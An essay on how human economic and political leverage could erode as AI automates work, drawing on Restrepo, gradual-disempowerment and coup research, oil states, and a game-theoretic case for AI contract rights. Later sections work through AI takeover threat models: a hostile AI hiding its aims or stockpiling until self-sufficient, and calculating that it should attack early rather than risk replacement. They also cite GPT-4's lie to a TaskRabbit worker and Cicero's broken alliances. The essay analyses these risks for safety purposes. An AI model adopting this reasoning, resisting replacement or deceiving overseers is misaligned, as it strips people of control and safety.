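People lose most of their leverage early. By the time machines do half the work, the economic cost if everyone stopped working is only a third of what it once was. Even when people do only a tenth of the work, stopping would still cause a worse recession than the pandemic did in 2020, when world output fell by about 3%. But a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept a 5% loss, particularly if it could add machines while the strikers used up their savings.

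The result changes if there is even one essential task that only people can do. Suppose this task has a weight of just 1% in the economy, machines do everything else, and the elasticity between the two is again 0.5. If x is the fraction of the task that still gets done, output is

Y = 1 / (0.01/x + 0.99)

| Share of these workers who stop | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
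| All | 100% |

A bottleneck like this restores the whole threat, but only if almost everyone who can do the task joins in. That is easier to organise in a small profession than in a whole country. The task must also be essential. If the elasticity were 2 instead of 0.5, losing the task entirely would reduce output by only 2%.

### Whether any bottleneck would last

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, argues that eventually no bottleneck would depend on people. He assumes that people learn how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. He calls this knowledge AGI. He also assumes that the available computing power grows without limit.

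In his model, the economy can get any type of work done by people or by computers:

work done = L + Q/α

L is the human labour that goes into this work, Q is the computing power, and α is how much computing it takes to match one unit of human labour. A high α means automation is possible but expensive. Restrepo uses a high α to represent work such as therapy, where a computer might need enormous resources to make up for the lack of a human touch.

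He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand or become infinitely valuable for output to keep rising. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed in amount while the economy keeps growing. He suggests this may include the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

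If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew. Each extra unit would become more valuable, until it was worth spending computing power on the task, however high α was. Computers therefore end up doing all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

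Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A converts computing power into output. Before AGI, computers could do little without people, but after it people only add to what computers produce. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by exactly that share. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

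Workers could earn more than they do today and still have almost no leverage. A worker would still save the economy some computing power, so wages would stay above zero. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be higher than before AGI.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's computing capacity grew at that rate, labour's share would take about 12 to 17 years to fall to half, and 17 to 22 years to fall to 1%, even if AGI existed now. These estimates are very rough, because an AI system might need much less computing than a brain to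 do the same job.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise several objections in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. One is that some work may be valuable only because a person does it. For example, nobody would watch sport for the same reasons if computers played it. They concede, however, that labour may still lose its importance, because output could grow without limit even if computers did only some of the work.

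A more damaging objection is to Restrepo's assumption that computing power will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they are subject to the same physical limits. Automation can also be possible long before it is worth paying for. One study that Thompson and colleagues cite estimated that for many visual tasks, people would stay cheaper than computers for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

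One of their examples is now dated. In 2025 they noted that the best AI had scored only 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, and that AI might need many orders of magnitude more computing to beat people at such tasks. Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, have since risen steeply. Their general point about cost still holds, but it is mainly a reason to expect people to keep their leverage for longer, not indefinitely.

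How workers lose their leverage also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually out of automated tasks. If firms lack the algorithm for a task, they automate it as soon as somebody finds one. Until then, workers whose tasks nobody can automate may earn unusually high wages, which drop suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. The last essential workers might therefore have more leverage than ever just before they lose it, but their high wages would give them little reason to strike.

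### Why governments and owners need people

Like employers, economies and states depend on human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions serve people partly because they cannot function without them. People can influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whether or not anyone campaigns for it.

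Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, fought the wars and ran the ministries, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their profits persuading politicians to allow more of it.

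*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), puts more weight on the motives of those in power. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some mineral-rich countries to serve their citizens poorly. A government funded by oil has less need to educate its people because it does not rely on taxing their work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give powerful people the same incentive on a larger scale. They describe automation beginning with hiring freezes and moving up through companies in waves of layoffs.

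Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster, deliberate way to remove the same protection. A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. An AI company's leaders could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later uses. As the *AI-enabled coups* summary points out, even dictators today rely on other people. Kapp had soldiers in Berlin but no civil servants who would take his orders, whereas someone with enough obedient AI systems might not need civil servants.

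*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because people who are losing their jobs and influence have a reason to interrupt that progress and, while the loss is still partial, some means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues defend it by arguing that competition pushes the economy, culture and the state in the same direction, so people cannot count on one to correct another. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

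### What happens in states that live on oil

Resource-rich states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments neglect people they do not need. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But those countries also differ from the rest in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and reported in 2011 that rising resource wealth did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears only from around 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, oil harms democracy most when the revenue goes directly to the government.

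Individual countries differ enormously. Equatorial Guinea became rich in oil in the 1990s under a president who has held power since 1979, and most of its people remain poor. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest courts and officials when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it saved much of the revenue for its citizens. The article *It's the rents, stupid!* blames the resource curse mainly on patronage and competition for a share of the revenue. It argues that institutions that enforce impartiality can reduce the harm, but that reforms will fail if they leave the underlying incentives in place.

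The Gulf monarchies are an intermediate case. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, where only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Citizens still receive free healthcare and well-paid public jobs, but they have little say in how the country is run. Kuwait had an unusually strong parliament for the region, but the emir suspended it in 2024. People whose labour a state hardly needs can therefore live comfortably, but their comfort depends on the ruler's choices.

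These cases suggest that a state's need for labour is one of several protections, and that protections in place before the wealth arrives can survive it. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and administrators, and must keep enough of them loyal. AI could remove that need too, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

### Votes, law and ownership

Pensioners show that people can have power without working. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and rarely dare to cut their pensions, because they vote in large numbers. An election can remove a government that has no economic need for its voters if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. If AI systems did those jobs, whether voters could remove the government would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

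Developers could train such systems to refuse illegal orders. That would recreate some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, and it might be more reliable, since no one can coerce a machine by threatening its family. However, whoever controls the training could remove the refusals or add a secret exception, while a general cannot quickly change soldiers' consciences. Outsiders would therefore need to be able to test the systems and check for changes, much as they would to verify an agreement between rival companies.

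Law also needs someone to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems may come to write and interpret laws too complex for people to follow without AI help. In the near term, though, courts could protect people's rights even after their labour loses its value, as they already protect the property of people who have never worked.

Ownership looks more promising because in Restrepo's model nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers. He suggests redistributing that income through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Alaska already does something similar with oil money, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could. Residents who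 depend on such a payment are less independent of the government that makes it. Kulveit and colleagues make the same objection to redistribution in general, which they think makes the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people.

Private shares would be harder for a government to cancel than a yearly payment, especially if millions of voters owned them. But Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality between the owners of AI and everyone else could give the owners overwhelming political power. Most people own few shares, and they can bargain for more most easily while employers and governments still need their work.

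### What a hostile AI system would need from people

A government that no longer needs its citizens is still a group of people with human needs. An AI system acting against people instead needs the data-centre chips it runs on, and today people supply almost everything that keeps those chips working.

| Need | What people do now | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run the grid, deliver fuel and repair lines | Power stations and grids that machines operate and maintain |
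| Chips | Mine and refine materials, build factory equipment and make the chips | The whole supply chain, run by machines |
| Repair | Replace broken chips, cables and cooling equipment | Robots that can repair data centres and each other |
| Transport | Load, drive and maintain lorries, trains and ships | Vehicles and ports that work without crews |

Losing some of these would hurt much sooner than losing others. A gas power station without fuel stops almost at once, whereas a solar panel can run for decades. Chips wear out over years. When Meta trained Llama 3, faults in its AI chips interrupted the training at a rate equivalent to about one fault a year for every ten chips. If every such fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half of them would be gone in less than seven years.

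Greater intelligence would not remove these needs. A system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but it would still need a factory to make the chip. The most advanced factories use lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. The dependence ends when the system becomes *self-sufficient*, meaning that machines under its control can produce and repair everything it needs, including more of those machines. Until then, people could eventually stop the system by refusing to supply a chemical or spare part that it needs and cannot make.

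However, a system could turn against people before it was self-sufficient if it had enough stocks to last until it was. If its chips and spare parts would last five years and it could build an independent supply chain in four, it could keep running even if everyone refused to work for it. A more capable system could find ways to use fewer chips, design simpler ones or build robots sooner. In the deterrence condition, greater capability therefore lowers m, the time until replacements arrive, and so does every robot factory that people build for ordinary commercial reasons.

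### Why refusal could fail earlier

People could lose this leverage while an AI system still depended on them. One reason is that the system could behave well until it no longer needed them. In the meantime, people would keep building power stations, chip factories and robots, as they already do for profit, and would have no reason to withdraw their support.

Waiting also carries risks for the system, since companies regularly replace their models. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of defeating people now and would have a 90% chance in three years. If its developer is 50% likely to replace it each year, waiting gives it only an 11% chance of surviving and then winning, so it does better to act now. If the yearly risk is 20%, waiting gives it a 46% chance. Frequent replacement could therefore provoke an early attempt, which people would be more likely to survive and learn from. Replacement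 would help less if the new systems had the same aims, because the original could then leave the attempt to them.

Concealment is another problem, because people can refuse to help a hostile system only if they know it is hostile and that they are helping it. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model had to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out computers. When the worker asked why it needed help, it claimed to be blind. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists this among several examples of AI deception, along with Cicero, Meta's system for the strategy game Diplomacy, which formed alliances with human players and then broke them. Deceiving the staff of a power station for years would go far beyond either example, but each worker might see only an ordinary job with ordinary pay.

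Even people who knew might keep working for money. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 technicians and ten million people have the right skills. Only one in a thousand of them would have to accept its offer, so a boycott would fail even if 99.8% of them joined. The system could get money by selling services online or by stealing it. It could also offer different groups different things, such as weapons to one government and medicines to another, and each might fear that if it refused, its rival would accept. The same problem makes rivals race, but here the AI system would benefit from it.

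Governments could respond with force, for example by cutting the power to a data centre or arresting people who worked for the system. They would have to find the data centre and agree that the system was dangerous. If the system ran on computers in many countries, one government might be able to keep it going by protecting it.

### A game between people and AI systems

Instead of threatening a hostile AI system, people could make peace worth more to it than war. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, rights that corporations already have. Their aim is human safety, and they do not assume that AI systems are conscious.

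The argument applies to AI systems of moderate power, which might escape or defeat human control but would run a serious risk by trying. It uses a game in which people and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs in the game are illustrative, and only their order matters for the basic result.

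| | People ignore AI | People attack AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores people** | 3,000 each | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 |
| **AI attacks people** | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so people and AI systems both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this situation because a company owns its AI systems and can delete any that don't do what it wants. A system with other goals can therefore expect people to shut it down, so it has a reason to attack first.

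Threatening punishment would not help, because the system already expects the worst that people can do. The same problem weakens a threat to withdraw cooperation. If the system thinks people will cut off its power anyway, it gains nothing by holding back.

A promise not to delete AI systems would be fragile. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people could still make AI systems work for them, but the law would transfer some of the benefit, t, to the AI systems. The AI systems would obey only if t exceeded the 1,000 they could get by fighting. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to people and leaving the AI systems alone is worth 3,000, so people would prefer this arrangement to leaving them alone if t were below 2,000. Any t between 1,000 and 2,000 therefore works. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, t would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The promise is also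 hard to believe, because people would gain by breaking it later.

A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the victim could not sue afterwards. But courts can enforce billions of small trades, and both sides gain from them. People might, for example, offer an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. An attack would end all future trade, so each side would have a reason not to attack.

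A simple extension of the game shows how much trade that takes. Suppose that peace also brings each side a gain of g every year from next year onwards, and that each values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings an extra 2,000 at once but loses the trade, so peace is better if

g × δ / (1 − δ) > 2,000

With a yearly gain of 100 from trade, peace is better than attacking if δ is 0.96, which makes future trade worth 2,400, but not if δ is 0.95, which makes it worth 1,900. Peace would therefore be easier to keep with a patient AI system than with an impatient one. Trade doesn't remove the need for trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. At a δ of 0.96, each side must be more than 71% confident that the other will be peaceful. If the yearly gain were 1,000, about 4% would be enough.

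One objection is that human labour may become worth too little for trade to matter. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some valuable tasks, and could still have a *comparative advantage* even if AI became better at everything. For example, an AI system that can design 1,000 parts or repair ten machines in an hour gives up 100 designs for each machine it repairs. If a person can repair one machine in an hour, the system gains by trading fewer than 100 designs for that repair.

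Restrepo's model shows the limit of this argument. The system could add chips and robots until it had enough for both designs and repairs, so it would not always have to choose between them. It would never pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same repair. If that cost kept falling, the person's pay might eventually buy less food, land and energy than they needed to live, even though trade would still be possible in principle.

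Meanwhile, an attack could become more tempting. If the economy grew tenfold, the extra gain from attacking might grow from 2,000 to 20,000. With the gain from trade still at 100 a year, peace would be better only if δ were above 0.995. In this game, the case for peace is therefore strongest while each side has a lot to offer the other, and much weaker after people have lost their economic importance.

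In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin connect the paper with an old comparison between people facing AGI and ants facing people. Some argue that AGI would keep people around because even weak partners can be useful. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot talk to them. Ants could clean pipes or guard crops if someone could explain what to do. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle, but people would still need to have something worth paying for.

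Salib and Goldstein accept that very powerful systems might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. They think comparative advantage could delay that point for a long time, and they do not claim that contract rights would prevent every conflict. Many people would also reject the peace they propose, because shutting down or retraining a system counts as an attack, so people would have to leave some systems running despite disliking their goals. A system that could own property and hire workers could also use its earnings to buy robots, power stations and chip factories, and so stop needing to trade sooner.
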